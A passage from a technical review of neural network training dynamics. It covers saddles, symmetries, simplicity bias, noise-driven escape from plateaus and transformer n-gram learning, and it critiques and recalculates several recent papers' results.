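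The onset for a particular training set is the largest singular value of the covariances in that sample, so it varies more between small training sets than between large ones. For a true strength of 0.5, its standard deviation is about 0.11 for 100 examples and 0.011 for 10,000. Each network still has a sharp onset, and only the average over many training sets looks smeared. An output that is unrelated to every input still has some covariance with them in a finite sample, so it gets its own transition at a β of roughly 1/√N for N examples.

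Networks with two hidden layers behaved similarly in the simulations. The data therefore control the heights of the saddles and the positions of the transitions in linear networks.

### Critical points that exist for any data

The architecture, as well as the data, shapes the error landscape, because copying a hidden unit turns a critical point of a narrow network into critical points of a wider one. Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, the preprint of their 2000 paper, start with a network with one hidden layer at its lowest error. They split one hidden unit, with input weights u and output weight v, into two copies that keep the input weights u and have output weights λv and (1 − λ)v. Every λ gives a critical point, so a single minimum of the narrow network becomes a line of critical points in the wider one.

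A short calculation shows what kind of critical points they are. Suppose the input weights of the two copies move apart along a direction d, while their average, weighted by λ and 1 − λ, stays at u. To second order, the error then changes by

½ λ(1 − λ) dᵀAd, where A = v Σ ℓ′ φ″(u·x) xxᵀ

The sum runs over the training examples, φ″ is the second derivative of the activation function, and ℓ′ is the derivative of an example's error with respect to the output. If all the eigenvalues of A are positive, the points on the line with λ between 0 and 1 are local minima and the rest are saddles. If they are all negative, the reverse is true. If A has eigenvalues of both signs, every point on the line is a saddle.

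The data enter through ℓ′, which measures the narrow network's remaining error. The architecture guarantees that the line exists, but whether a network can get stuck on it depends on the data. With one input and no bias, A is a single number, and unless it is zero, part of the line consists of local minima. With many inputs, A can more easily have eigenvalues of both signs. For linear units, φ″ is zero, so this test is inconclusive, but Kawaguchi's theorem rules out poor local minima in that case.

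Fukumizu and Amari also describe how such a line could cause a plateau. Noise in training moves the network at random along the stretch of local minima, where the error is constant, until it reaches the stretch of saddles and escapes. In deep linear networks, plateaus instead come from a small gradient near one saddle.

*Embedding Principle of Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) extends the construction to networks of any depth. A follow-up, *Embedding Principle* (2021), proves that the same map from narrow to wide networks works for any data, loss function and activation function.

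Local minima seem to be rarer in deeper layers. In *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks*, Petzka and Sminchisescu (2021) applied a construction for local minima to these layers and found that it more often gives saddles. They also proved that sigmoid networks of any width can have poor local minima, although it is possible to leave the region these minima form along a path where the error never rises. A description of the landscape alone therefore cannot guarantee that gradient descent finds the best fit. A proof would also need assumptions about the starting weights, the noise or the data.

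### What symmetry supplies and what the data add

Many of these critical points come from symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the error the same. According to the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), these symmetries shape the landscape and constrain how networks move through it during training.

A simple case is a network with two weights, a and b, and error (ab − η)². Reversing the signs of both weights leaves the error unchanged, so the gradient at the origin must equal its own negative and is therefore zero. This makes the origin a critical point for every η, but its Hessian eigenvalues, 2η and −2η, and its error, η² above the best fit, depend on the data. A strong relation in the data makes the saddle high and sharply curved, while with no relation η is zero and the origin is a global minimum.

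The same reasoning explains the critical points with two identical hidden units, because swapping the units changes nothing. The data determine the error at such a point and whether separating the units would reduce it.

The architectural and data-based explanations are therefore compatible. In a deep linear network, the width of the narrowest layer sets the maximum number of levels, and the data determine how many exist. Ersoy and colleagues are right that the data shape the basins, if this means that the data determine the basins' number, height and order. However, the presence of saddles does not by itself show that the data have structure.

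Transitions in β can also be described as broken symmetries. With one hidden layer and β above the onset, the trained network is at the origin. Below the onset, it settles at either (a, b) or (−a, −b), which breaks the symmetry between them. Ladewig and colleagues plan to develop this description, and they credit *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) with the broader hypothesis that parameter symmetries explain the hierarchy of the landscape.

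### Simple statistics first in images

Nobody can list the saddles for natural data, but researchers can test whether networks learn the regularities in the data in a consistent order. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on real photographs and tested them throughout training on altered images. In one test, they edited images from one class so that their pixel averages and covariances matched those of another class. An edited image of an aeroplane might have the statistics of a truck but still look roughly like an aeroplane.

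Early in training, the networks tended to classify images by their statistics. After 1,024 steps, one family of convolutional networks assigned over 40 per cent of the edited CIFAR-10 images to the class whose statistics the images matched, compared with 10 per cent expected from guessing. By the end of training at 65,536 steps, the figure had often fallen below 10 per cent. Another test used images that were random except that they matched either the averages of a class or both its averages and covariances. Accuracy peaked earlier and lower on images that matched only the averages. Network size made little difference.

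This order resembles the one in linear networks, but linear theory explains only part of it. A linear network can use the covariances between pixels and class labels, which depend on the average image of each class and how common the class is. It cannot use differences in pixel covariance between classes. Belrose and colleagues explain the order without saddles. They expand the loss in powers of the inputs and argue that the low-order terms matter most at the start of training, so gradient descent reduces them first.

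Their results also show that random images with the averages and covariances of an MNIST class are clearly recognisable as digits, while the CIFAR-10 equivalents look nothing like their classes. MNIST is therefore an unusually favourable data set for a theory based on covariances, and the transitions found in the digit experiments may not carry over to richer images.

### Simple statistics first in text

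The simplest statistic of text is how often each token (a word or part of a word) occurs, and the next simplest is how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs. Belrose and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on random text generated from these frequencies. The models' early performance peaked first on text that matched only the single-token frequencies, and then on text that matched the pair frequencies. Repeated runs with different random seeds, up to ten for the smaller models, gave nearly the same curves. This is good evidence that chance differences between runs have little effect on the order, though the runs shared an architecture and training procedure as well as the data.

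Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) come closer to the saddle account in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, because they control the data exactly. They generated sequences of 20 tokens in which tokens interact in groups of four, and trained a simplified transformer to fill in missing tokens. Its attention weights do not depend on the input, and a squaring function between the layers limits the interactions it can represent. The error on new sequences levelled off near the lowest value possible with interactions between two tokens, levelled off again near the lowest for three, and then approached the lowest for four.

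In a two-layer version with numbers as tokens, the prediction for the missing token is

y = Σ aⱼxⱼ + Σ aⱼ(Σ bⱼₖxₖ)²

where the a's are the second-layer weights and the b's the first-layer weights. If all the b's are zero, the gradient with respect to them is zero for any data, because they enter only through a square. Once the a's have found the best linear prediction, the network is at a critical point. Whether a small first-layer weight then grows depends on averages of products of three tokens. For Gaussian data centred on zero these averages vanish, and the first layer has nothing to add. For data with suitable three-way correlations, the point is unstable and the network moves on to the next level. Here the architecture supplies the critical point and the data open the way out, as in the network with two weights.

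To study real text, Rende and colleagues used their simplified transformers to rewrite children's stories from the TinyStories data set, keeping only interactions up to a certain order. They then trained a standard transformer on the original stories and tested it on the rewritten ones.

| Largest group of interacting tokens in the test text | When the transformer stopped improving |
|---|---|
| 3 | after about 10,000 steps |
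| 9 | after about 30,000 steps |
| 33 | still improving at 100,000 steps |

A second transformer, trained to predict the next token, also learned low-order interactions first, although its error fell smoothly. Networks can therefore learn in this order with or without visible plateaus, so the order alone does not show that a network passed any saddles. The rewriting is also imperfect, since the new text may keep traces of the original stories.

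The amount of data also affects what a network learns. Rende and colleagues cite work by Cagnetta and others on artificial grammars, in which larger training sets let transformers learn correlations over longer distances. These correlations are weak, so in a small sample they are hard to tell from accidental ones, as with weak features in a linear network.

### The same examples, different basins

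The data alone do not determine the solution. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found that repeated training on the same examples can teach a network different things. They studied copies of BERT, a transformer already trained on a large amount of text, after further training on a specific task. The runs differed only in the random starting values of the final classification layer and the order of the examples.

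In the main task, the network predicts whether one sentence follows from another. "The nurse thanked the pilot" does not imply "The pilot thanked the nurse", but a network that only checks for shared words will predict that it does. The copies performed similarly on ordinary test examples but very differently on sentence pairs designed to expose this shortcut.

Juneja and colleagues tested whether this difference also appeared in the landscape by measuring the loss on ordinary held-out examples along straight lines between networks. They found no large barriers among the five networks that did best on the trick sentences, or among the five that did worst, but lines between the two groups crossed a clear barrier.

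They then grouped all the networks by the convexity gap, the height of the largest barrier on any part of the line between two networks, and found two clusters. Networks in the smaller cluster treated a sentence as an unordered set of words, while those in the larger one used grammatical structure but relied on a different shortcut, accepting any phrase that formed a grammatical unit of the original sentence. Cluster membership predicted performance on the trick sentences much better than the sharpness of the minimum did. Similar clusters appeared when networks were trained to judge whether two questions mean the same thing or whether a sentence is grammatical.

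Longer training did not remove the difference. On the question task, some networks near the boundary drifted into the larger cluster, but those near the centre of either cluster became more firmly part of it. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the clusters are separate local minima that trap training.

That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the measurements. A barrier on a straight line does not rule out a curved path around it, and such paths usually exist between trained networks. The loss was also measured on held-out examples, whereas training follows the loss on the training examples. The clusters differed somewhat on ordinary test examples too, so the basins may reflect general quality as well as strategy. The result still shows that networks trained on the same data can adopt different strategies depending on chance events. The data presumably allow both strategies, because sharing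 many words is often a reliable sign that one sentence follows from another.

### The same landscape, a different optimiser

The training algorithm can also change what a network learns from the same data. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with Muon, a fast optimiser used for large language models such as DeepSeek-V4. Gradient descent changes a weight matrix most along the directions in which the gradient is strongest. Muon first adjusts the update so that all its singular values are approximately 1, which changes the matrix by about the same amount in every direction that has a gradient.

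Muon largely removes the effect of saddles because it scales even the tiny gradient near a saddle up to a full step. In a linear network with one hidden layer and small, aligned starting weights, each singular value of the weight matrices then grows at the same constant rate until it reaches √η, where η is the strength of the corresponding feature. This takes 0.97, 0.74 and 0.55 units of time for features of strength 0.95, 0.55 and 0.3, so the network finishes learning the weakest feature first, whereas with gradient descent it finishes that feature last. The saddles and their heights are the same under both methods, so the landscape alone does not determine the order of learning.

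Dragutinović and colleagues tested a nonlinear case by adding a bright pixel to each MNIST image, in a position that revealed the digit. A convolutional network could then use either the shape or the pixel. When the two indicated different digits in test images, networks trained with gradient descent mostly relied on the shape, while those trained with Muon mostly relied on the pixel. As the pixel got brighter, gradient descent lost its advantage in recognising digits without it and Muon became the better choice, because always learning the strongest feature first helps only if that feature is the useful one.

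In another task, a linear network had to translate from any of seven input formats to any of seven output formats through a shared hidden layer. It saw 14 of the 49 combinations during training. Gradient descent and a simplified version of Muon both reached zero error on these, so training error does not distinguish the two solutions, but only the network trained with gradient descent handled the other 35 combinations. Its hidden layer had a rank of about 4, the minimum for the task, while the effective rank of the Muon-trained network was much higher.

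A weight penalty would narrow this freedom. It gives different losses to solutions with the same error, and in a fully connected linear network with one hidden layer it leaves only one function at the minimum. Any optimiser that reaches the minimum must therefore produce the same function. With more hidden layers there are several minima, and the optimiser can again affect which one the network reaches. The Muon results are therefore better evidence about training runs than about the equal-loss points in a sweep over β.

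The effect also occurs in nonlinear networks. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a small transformer to continue sequences that count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. With gradient descent, the transformer also learned to count in steps of −2, which it had never seen, nearly as well as in steps of 2. With Muon, it did much worse on the unseen step. Changing the order of the training data did not help Muon, but making the network learn its weights in a set order did. This suggests that the gradual sequence of solutions itself helps a network find shared structure, although the evidence so far comes only from small, artificial tasks.

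## Experiments on noise and the time needed to leave a basin

A network needs noise to escape a local minimum but can move away from a nearby saddle without it. Varying the noise should therefore show which of the two is slowing training. Experiments of this kind on linear networks, a small transformer and a small recurrent network have given conflicting results.

### How noise carries a network over a barrier

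The theory of noise-driven escape comes from physics and chemistry. According to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), engineers use the same theory to work out whether a ship will capsize in random waves. If τ is the average time to escape, ΔE the height of the barrier and T the temperature, the Arrhenius law states that

ln τ = ln τ₀ + ΔE/T

where τ₀ depends on the shape of the basin and the pass. In mini-batch training, also called stochastic gradient descent (SGD), T is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, so the law makes ln τ a linear function of batch size divided by learning rate. Suppose that a network needs 100 steps to escape with batches of 32 and 1,000 steps with batches of 64. With batches of 128 it would need 100,000.

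Noise matters much less near a strict saddle. In the example x² − y², y grows by a factor of 1.2 per step even without noise. A random kick that makes the starting value of y ten times as large shortens the escape by only 13 steps. Noise can also delay the escape, for instance by repeatedly pushing the network back along the descending direction.

The strength of SGD noise varies with position and direction, whereas the Arrhenius law assumes it is uniform. With squared error, the noise is stronger where the network fits badly. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) cites a theoretical result that the escape rate then depends on the logarithm of the loss rather than the loss itself. Each small rise dE is divided by a temperature proportional to E, and these contributions add up to the logarithm of the ratio between the loss at the saddle and the loss at the minimum.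 In this simple version, ln τ is still linear in batch size over learning rate, but the slope no longer measures the height of the barrier.

### Linear networks placed in low-rank states

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) tested whether noise-driven escape could produce grokking. They used the linear network from the earlier annealing sweep, with two hidden layers, 170 weights and two features of strengths 0.9 and 0.8. They trained it on 512 examples in batches of 64, with a learning rate of 0.08 and β = 0.32.

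To trap the network, the researchers first trained it at a higher β, where it lost one or both features, then lowered β to 0.32 and waited. They measured success by the test error and repeated each experiment with 50 random seeds.

| Starting state | Time to reach the state with both features |
|---|---|
| random weights | about 10 epochs |
| stronger feature only | about 5,500 epochs |
| no features | over 10,000 epochs |

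The network that started with no features gained none for more than 7,000 epochs, then gained one, and gained the other after a further delay. Ersoy and Wiesner conclude that being trapped in a metastable state can delay learning by a factor of hundreds or more, and that the delay should come in stages when a network has several features to learn.

This experiment did not produce the usual gap between training and test performance, because the network had plenty of data for two features. Another experiment therefore used only 25 training examples, with β = 0.0025 and a learning rate of 0.1, and again started from a network with one feature. The training error quickly fell to a plateau, while the test error levelled off at a higher value. After about 1,500 epochs the network learned the second feature, and the test error dropped sharply to nearly the level of the training error.

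The curve resembles grokking, but in ordinary grokking the network fits its training data long before it generalises. Here the training error also fell at the transition, because the network had not yet learned the second feature from the training data. Ersoy and Wiesner acknowledge that their linear network cannot memorise, and argue that memorisation may not be essential to grokking. But an explanation of ordinary grokking has to account for why a network still changes after it has fitted its training data.

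It is also doubtful that noise ended this plateau. The appendix gives a batch size of 64, which is larger than the training set of 25. Unless the batches were drawn with replacement, every step used all the data and there was no mini-batch noise. A network can leave such a plateau without noise if a trace of the missing feature remains. If each layer has a weight a in the missing direction, gradient flow gives

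da/dt = ηa² − βa

as long as a is small. With η = 0.8 and β = 0.0025, the barrier is at a = 0.003. A network that starts at a = 0.01 is already past it, but still takes 150 units of time to learn the feature, which is 1,500 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. A slow, noiseless departure from the neighbourhood of a saddle could therefore produce the same curve.

### Which state has the lower loss?

A trap can explain delayed learning only if the network is moving from a higher minimum to a lower one. Ersoy and Wiesner state that at β = 0.32 the lowest minimum has both features. The exact theory by Ladewig and colleagues implies that it has only the stronger feature, which is the state described as a trap. The network can still hold both features at this β, but 0.32 is above the weaker feature's equal-loss point (0.295) and below the stronger feature's (0.345).

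The paper's own equations lead to the same result. If w is the learned strength of the weaker feature, its stationary points satisfy

w − 0.8 + 0.32 w^(−1/3) = 0

This equation has two solutions, w = 0.093 at the barrier and w = 0.343 at the learned state. The paper places the barrier at w = 0.41, which matches neither solution. The next table gives the corresponding losses, using the paper's formula for the barrier height. The loss in that formula is half the one in the earlier sections on linear networks.

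| Weaker feature at β = 0.32 | Published value | Recalculated value |
|---|---|---|
| learned strength at the barrier | 0.41 | 0.093 |
| height of the barrier above the state without the feature | 0.003 | 0.028 |
| loss of the learned state relative to the state without the feature | lower | higher by 0.020 |

A network that gains the weaker feature under these conditions has moved to a minimum with higher error. The barrier to returning is only 0.009, so by the Arrhenius law the network should return much faster than it escaped. The fast convergence from random weights shows only that those weights started on the same side of the barrier as the state with both features, not that this state has the lowest error.

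The paper normalises β inconsistently. Its first formula for the loss has a penalty of (β/2)w^(2/3) per feature, but its stationarity condition and its formula for the barrier both require three times as much, one share for each layer. The experiments must have used the larger penalty, because the two features disappeared at β = 0.36 and 0.42 in the sweep, whereas under the first formula they would survive until 1.05 and 1.23. The first formula therefore cannot justify the interpretation, even though it would make β = 0.32 equivalent to 0.107 and the state with both features the lowest.

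Chance differences between training sets do not help much. To prepare the trap, Ersoy and Wiesner trained the network at β = 0.361, and it lost its weaker feature. With three weight matrices, the learned state vanishes at 1.19 times the equal-loss point, whatever the feature's strength. The equal-loss point was therefore at most about 0.361/1.19 = 0.303, unless noise removed the feature before the learned state vanished.

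The figure caption gives β = 0.03, while the text and appendix give 0.32. If 0.03 is correct, the state with both features would indeed be much lower, but the barrier would be only about 0.00002.

### The Arrhenius fit

Ersoy and Wiesner also measured how the escape time τ depends on the learning rate. They used five learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.005, ran 50 seeds at each, and fixed the batch size at 64. A plot of ln τ against the inverse temperature was close to a straight line, with R² = 0.991. Its slope gave an effective barrier of 0.15 ± 0.05.

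The straight line is some evidence for an exponential law. Escape would take more epochs at lower learning rates even without a barrier, because each step covers less distance. But if the escape time were inversely proportional to the learning rate, or followed any other power law, the same plot with these five rates would have R² = 0.91, and the observed fit is better than that. The experiment does not test how escape time depends on batch size, because the batch size never changed.

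The slope is harder to explain because the fitted barrier is about fifty times the published value of 0.003, though only about five times the recalculated 0.028. (The published value may come from a lost factor of two, since halving β to 0.16 in the formula gives 0.003.) Ersoy and Wiesner attribute the discrepancy to the other 169 directions in weight space. They reason that the pass is broader than the basin and that this raises the effective barrier.

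That explanation does not work. In their formula, the curvatures multiply the escape time by a factor that does not depend on temperature, so they shift the line in the plot up or down without changing its slope. The published correction also has the wrong sign, since a broad saddle is easier to find and should shorten the escape time. The discrepancy more likely comes from the temperature scale, which they estimated from the total variance of the gradient. If the noise in the escape direction is five times weaker than this estimate implies, the fitted barrier is five times too high.

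Within the trapping experiment, the barrier to gaining the stronger feature is 0.021, lower than the 0.028 for the weaker one. Yet the network took longer to gain the stronger feature, over 7,000 epochs against about 5,500. Such waiting times vary greatly between runs, so the difference matters only if these figures are averages over many seeds.

### Why mini-batch noise may not restore a lost feature

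Mini-batch noise should hardly ever restore a missing feature in a linear network, because the ε³ argument showing that the origin is a local minimum also applies to each batch. If the missing feature has a weight of ε in each of the three layers, a batch pushes each weight outward in proportion to gε², where g is the covariance between the relevant input and output in that batch. The penalty pulls each weight back in proportion to βε, which is larger than the outward push when ε is small.

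With ε = 0.01 and β = 0.32, a batch would need g = 32 to make the weight grow. In batches of 64 from the trapping experiment, g averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.16. The penalty also shrinks ε by 2.6 per cent per step, or almost a fifth per epoch. After a few hundred epochs, only rounding errors should remain of the missing feature. The reported escapes after thousands of epochs are therefore hard to reconcile with plain SGD, the only optimiser the paper names.

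Wang and Jacot proved that, with a small enough penalty and learning rate, SGD can lose features but not regain them in networks with at least two hidden layers trained to fill in the missing entries of a matrix. They define a region around all the minima of rank r or less. From any starting point, SGD eventually enters this region with probability one (for r of at least 1), and it can never leave.

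The proof that SGD can always lose rank relies on an unlikely sequence of random choices. Each step uses one known entry of the matrix, chosen at random. If every choice falls in the same r columns for long enough, the penalty wipes out the other columns. Wang and Jacot acknowledge that the average wait for such a sequence can be extremely long. In one of their experiments, the network was trained on three known entries of a 2-by-2 matrix, two of them in the same column, with a penalty of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.2. Even fifty consecutive draws from that column have a probability of only about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Yet the network dropped to rank 1 after about 2,000 steps, so the jumps seen in practice probably happen in another way.

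The 2-by-2 experiment also shows why losing rank can be useful. The known entries were 1, 0.25 and 1, and the network had to fill in the fourth. A rank-1 matrix requires the value 4, but gradient descent almost always settles on a rank-2 solution with a small value. Wang and Jacot copied the network at different times during training and trained the copies with a weak penalty and a low learning rate. Only the copies made after the jump recovered the missing entry. With a harder matrix, all five four-layer networks jumped within 5,000 steps, but none of the five three-layer networks did.

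Wang and Jacot reject the approximation behind the Arrhenius law, which treats the noise as Gaussian and equally strong in all directions. Under that approximation, a network could move between any two minima and would spend most of its time in the lower ones. Their theorem depends on the rank of a minimum rather than its loss. The two accounts differ in several assumptions.

| | Ersoy and Wiesner | Wang and Jacot |
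|---|---|---|
| Task | predict two Gaussian outputs | fill in the missing entries of a matrix |
| Noise in the theory | constant Gaussian noise | random choice of one entry per step, with replacement |
| Noise along a missing feature | as strong as elsewhere | disappears as the weights shrink |
| Penalty and learning rate | noise weak compared with the barrier | both below explicit limits |
| Possible jumps | to higher or lower rank | to lower rank only |

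The theorem does not strictly rule out the reported escapes. Wang and Jacot expect the one-way property to hold for squared error in general, but their proof covers only matrix completion. For a matrix with entries up to 0.9, layers of width 10 and a penalty of 0.32, the proof also requires a learning rate below about 10⁻¹⁴, whereas the trapping experiment used 0.08. The proof's limits are probably much stricter than necessary, since the comparison of ε² with ε also works at ordinary learning rates.

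Noise also vanishes along unlearned features when there is no penalty. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, derived the strength of the noise along each feature, assuming aligned and balanced weights. If the outputs contain no random error, the noise is zero when the network has learned none of the feature and when it has learned all of it. In a network with four layers, the noise peaks when the feature is 60 per cent learned, well after the network has left the saddle.

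In the simulations, SGD learned the features in the same order as gradient descent but took longer to learn each one. The noise thus preserved the sequence of saddles but increased the time spent at each. This agrees with the saddle account, in which a network does not need noise to make progress, but it does not help a network trapped by a penalty.

### A plateau that lasts longer with more noise

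The clearest evidence that noise can hinder escape comes from an experiment on a transformer. In *Marginals Before Conditionals*, Sahasrabudhe (2026) designed a task in which a string of six characters has K possible answers and a two-character selector determines which one is correct. A network that ignores the selector does best by giving each of the K answers equal probability, which yields a cross-entropy of log K.

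The loss of the transformer, which had four layers and about 600,000 weights, reached this level within a few hundred steps, stayed there for up to several thousand, and then fell to nearly zero. For values of K from 3 to 36, the plateau's height was within a few per cent of log K. Its length did not depend on K when the total number of examples was fixed. The plateau lasted about 1,600 steps with 10,000 examples and about 3,950 with 20,000.

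Sahasrabudhe measured the curvature of the loss on the plateau. For K = 20, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was about 2.8 and the smallest about −0.005. After the transition, the smallest eigenvalue was slightly positive. The plateau therefore looks like a saddle with one or more directions of very shallow descent rather than a local minimum.

The sign of the smallest eigenvalue is more reliable than its size. Sahasrabudhe used 50 rounds of power iteration. When the largest eigenvalue is 2.8, the usual form of this method separates an eigenvalue of −0.005 from one of zero by only 0.2 per cent per round. The estimate is therefore an average over many nearly flat directions, and the true minimum can only be lower. The sign stayed the same with batches of 256 to 2,048 examples and with up to 200 rounds. The size varied between checkpoints, and the average ratio of largest to smallest eigenvalue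 for K = 20 was 12,100, compared with the 560 implied by the quoted values of 2.8 and −0.005.

This curvature also does not predict how long the plateau lasts. With plain gradient descent and the learning rate of 0.001, a disturbance along a direction with eigenvalue −0.005 would take 200,000 steps to grow by a factor of e. The transformer took about 3,200 steps in all. It was trained with AdamW, which takes larger steps than gradient descent where gradients are small, so the Hessian alone does not determine the length of the plateau.

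To test the effect of noise, Sahasrabudhe varied the learning rate with the batch size fixed at 128. The wait grew by a factor of 3.6, from 2,100 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003 to 7,550 at 0.002. At 0.005 the network did not learn the task. Under the Arrhenius law, a higher learning rate should have shortened the wait.

Smaller batches also delayed the transition.

| Batch size | Steps before the transition | Examples processed |
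|---|---|---|
| 32 | 23,200 | 742,000 |
| 64 | 7,200 | 461,000 |
| 128 | 3,200 | 410,000 |
| 256 | 1,600 | 410,000 |
| 512 | 1,000 | 512,000 |

Sahasrabudhe measures the delay in examples processed, which makes it at most 1.8-fold. He attributes most of the 23-fold difference in steps to the amount of data each step uses. But steps are the appropriate unit for a comparison with the Arrhenius law, because at a fixed learning rate, noiseless training would take the same number of steps to pass a saddle at any batch size. When time is measured in steps, noise has a large effect, in the opposite direction from the one the law predicts.

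Most of these results come from a single random seed. Where Sahasrabudhe ran three seeds, the standard deviation was between 22 and 71 per cent of the mean, so a 1.8-fold difference between single runs means little. The three-seed averages also do not always rise with the learning rate. For K = 10, they were 5,950 steps at 0.003, 9,867 at 0.005 and 8,533 at 0.007. The best support for a delay comes from K = 20, where raising the rate from 0.002 to 0.003 lengthened the average wait from 5,750 steps to 30,300.

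Sahasrabudhe attributes the delay to an entropic force, meaning that random steps tend to keep the network in the state that ignores the selector, where the gradients of competing answers cancel. Most of the noise may also lie along the steep directions, where it does not help the network find the shallow downhill direction. These proposals are plausible but untested, because the experiments did not measure the direction of the noise.

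The way AdamW scales its updates is a simpler partial explanation. It divides each weight's average gradient by the gradient's typical size, which includes the noise. When noise dominates, this typical size is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size. Reducing the batch size from 512 to 32 would then slow the systematic part of the movement by a factor of four, regardless of the landscape. A high learning rate can also delay learning because large steps make training unstable in steep directions.

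Noise also delayed escape in a larger set of runs. Aquino-Michaels (2026), in *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory*, trained a recurrent network with about 78,000 weights to recall which value had followed a given key in a sequence of mostly distracting tokens. Accuracy either stayed near 3 per cent for hundreds or thousands of steps and then rose above 90 per cent, or never rose. The main noise experiment used eight seeds for each combination of five batch sizes and three learning rates. Of the 120 runs, 45 escaped.

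Aquino-Michaels fitted the chance of escaping at each moment as a function of learning rate and gradient noise, defining noise as the squared learning rate divided by the batch size. In the fit, halving the batch size, which doubles the noise, cuts the chance to about a third. Doubling the learning rate while holding the noise constant raises it about eightfold. When only the learning rate changes, the two effects nearly cancel. This may be why studies that vary only the learning rate disagree, since their results depend on whether faster movement or stronger noise matters more in the range they cover.

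Aquino-Michaels relates the fit to Ersoy and Wiesner's work because both use learning rate and batch size as variables. But the batch-size effects have opposite signs, since the Arrhenius law predicts that smaller batches speed up escape. This network also trained with AdamW, so the optimiser could explain part of the delay here too. Neither study shows that noise would prolong a plateau under plain SGD.

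The transformer task also casts some doubt on the idea of one basin per feature. In a variant with two selectors, one choosing among five groups and the other among four answers within a group, a network could have learned the selectors one after the other. Instead, its loss stayed at log 20 and then fell to nearly zero without a plateau at log 5. Only one such run succeeded, and the larger version was still on its first plateau after 100,000 steps.

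### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The three positions are that noise releases a trapped network, that mini-batch noise cannot restore what a network has lost, and that noise keeps a network on a plateau it could leave by itself. One experiment could test all three by saving a network midway through its plateau and continuing training from that point in several ways, using plain SGD at one low learning rate and counting steps.

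| Training after the saved point | Minimum, Arrhenius noise | Minimum, one-way noise | Saddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| all the data at every step | never leaves | never leaves | leaves |
| small batches | leaves, sooner with smaller batches | does not gain features | leaves, perhaps later |
| all the data, plus equal random noise in every direction | leaves | leaves | leaves |

Training on all the data from the saved point distinguishes a saddle from a minimum. If the network stays there, training with small batches tests whether ordinary mini-batch noise can move it away, and adding noise tests whether a barrier of reasonable height was holding it in place. Each condition would need at least twenty seeds because runs in the existing studies vary widely. Measuring the gradient and the lowest Hessian eigenvalue at the saved point would provide an independent check.

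The linear network is the best place to start because its barriers are known exactly. At β = 0.2, the state with both features is the lowest, and the barrier to gaining the weaker one is 0.0064, less than a quarter of its height at β = 0.32. If the Arrhenius account is right, the slope of ln τ against the ratio of batch size to learning rate should be smaller at β = 0.2 by about the same factor, apart from any change in the strength of the noise. If Wang and Jacot's mechanism dominates, the network should stay at rank 1 at both values of β throughout any practical training run.

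## Observed plateaus and sudden drops in transformer training

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also go through plateaus and sudden drops on some tasks, but no exact theory describes their training. A language model learns next-token prediction, assigning a probability to each token that could come next in a text. At each position, its attention layers compute weighted averages of information from earlier tokens, with weights that depend on the tokens and their positions.

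### From one previous token to two

A bigram model predicts the next token from the last token alone, and a trigram model uses the last two. Suppose a sequence consists of the letters A and B, and the next letter repeats the last one with probability 0.9 if the last two letters are the same and 0.4 if they differ. The last two letters are then the same 80 per cent of the time, so the overall probability of a repeat is 0.8.

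| Letters used | Predicted probability of a repeat | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| last one | 0.8 | 0.500 |
| last two | 0.9 or 0.4 | 0.395 |

A minimal model of this task has three weights, u, a and b. Its log-odds of a repeat are u + ab·s, where s is 1 if the last two letters are the same and −1 if they differ. Here a represents how strongly a first attention layer copies the letter before last, and b represents how strongly a second layer uses the copy.

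The best bigram model has a = b = 0 and u = ln 4. It underestimates the chance of a repeat by 0.1 in 80 per cent of cases and overestimates it by 0.4 in the other 20 per cent. These errors cancel, so the gradient for u is zero. The gradient for a is proportional to b and the gradient for b is proportional to a, so both are also zero. Near this point the loss is about 0.500 − 0.16ab, so the point is a strict saddle of the same kind as in the two-weight linear network.

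Training from small weights reaches the bigram solution first because u has a sizeable gradient from the start, while a and b each have a small gradient as long as the other is small. If a and b are both 0.001 when u has settled, gradient flow takes about 29 units of time to bring them to 0.1, during which the loss falls by less than 0.002. Over the next 17 units, the loss falls to about 0.41.

### Short-context solutions in a simplified transformer

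In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) studied a harder version of this task. Every training sequence has its own random table of transition probabilities, so the model has to estimate the probabilities from the sequence instead of memorising one rule. A bigram solution finds earlier occurrences of the last token and counts which tokens followed them. A trigram solution does the same with the last two tokens as a pair.

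Varre and colleagues analysed a transformer consisting of only two attention layers. Each attention head in the first layer copies the token a fixed distance back. The second layer compares these copies with the most recent tokens and averages the tokens that followed each match. Switching off a head shortens the context the model uses. They proved that the gradient almost vanishes at these shorter-context solutions, for any number of distinct tokens and any full context length.

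The proof generalises the cancellation in the A and B example. The gradient for each weight is the average of the model's prediction error times the sensitivity of its log-probabilities to that weight. If both the prediction and this sensitivity depend only on the last few tokens, older tokens affect the gradient only through the average error for each sequence of recent tokens. That average is zero if the prediction is correct given the recent tokens alone.

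The points are only "near-stationary" for two reasons. The model estimates probabilities from a sequence of finite length T, so its counts are noisy. Its attention weights also have a finite scale c, so it gives a little attention to tokens that do not match. The length of the gradient is at most of order

√c × (mean squared error of the counts) + T√c e^(−c)

and it vanishes if T and c go to infinity together. According to the paper, the first term shrinks exponentially with T. The mean squared error of an observed frequency normally shrinks only as 1/T, but even then the whole expression goes to zero if c grows in proportion to T, just much more slowly.

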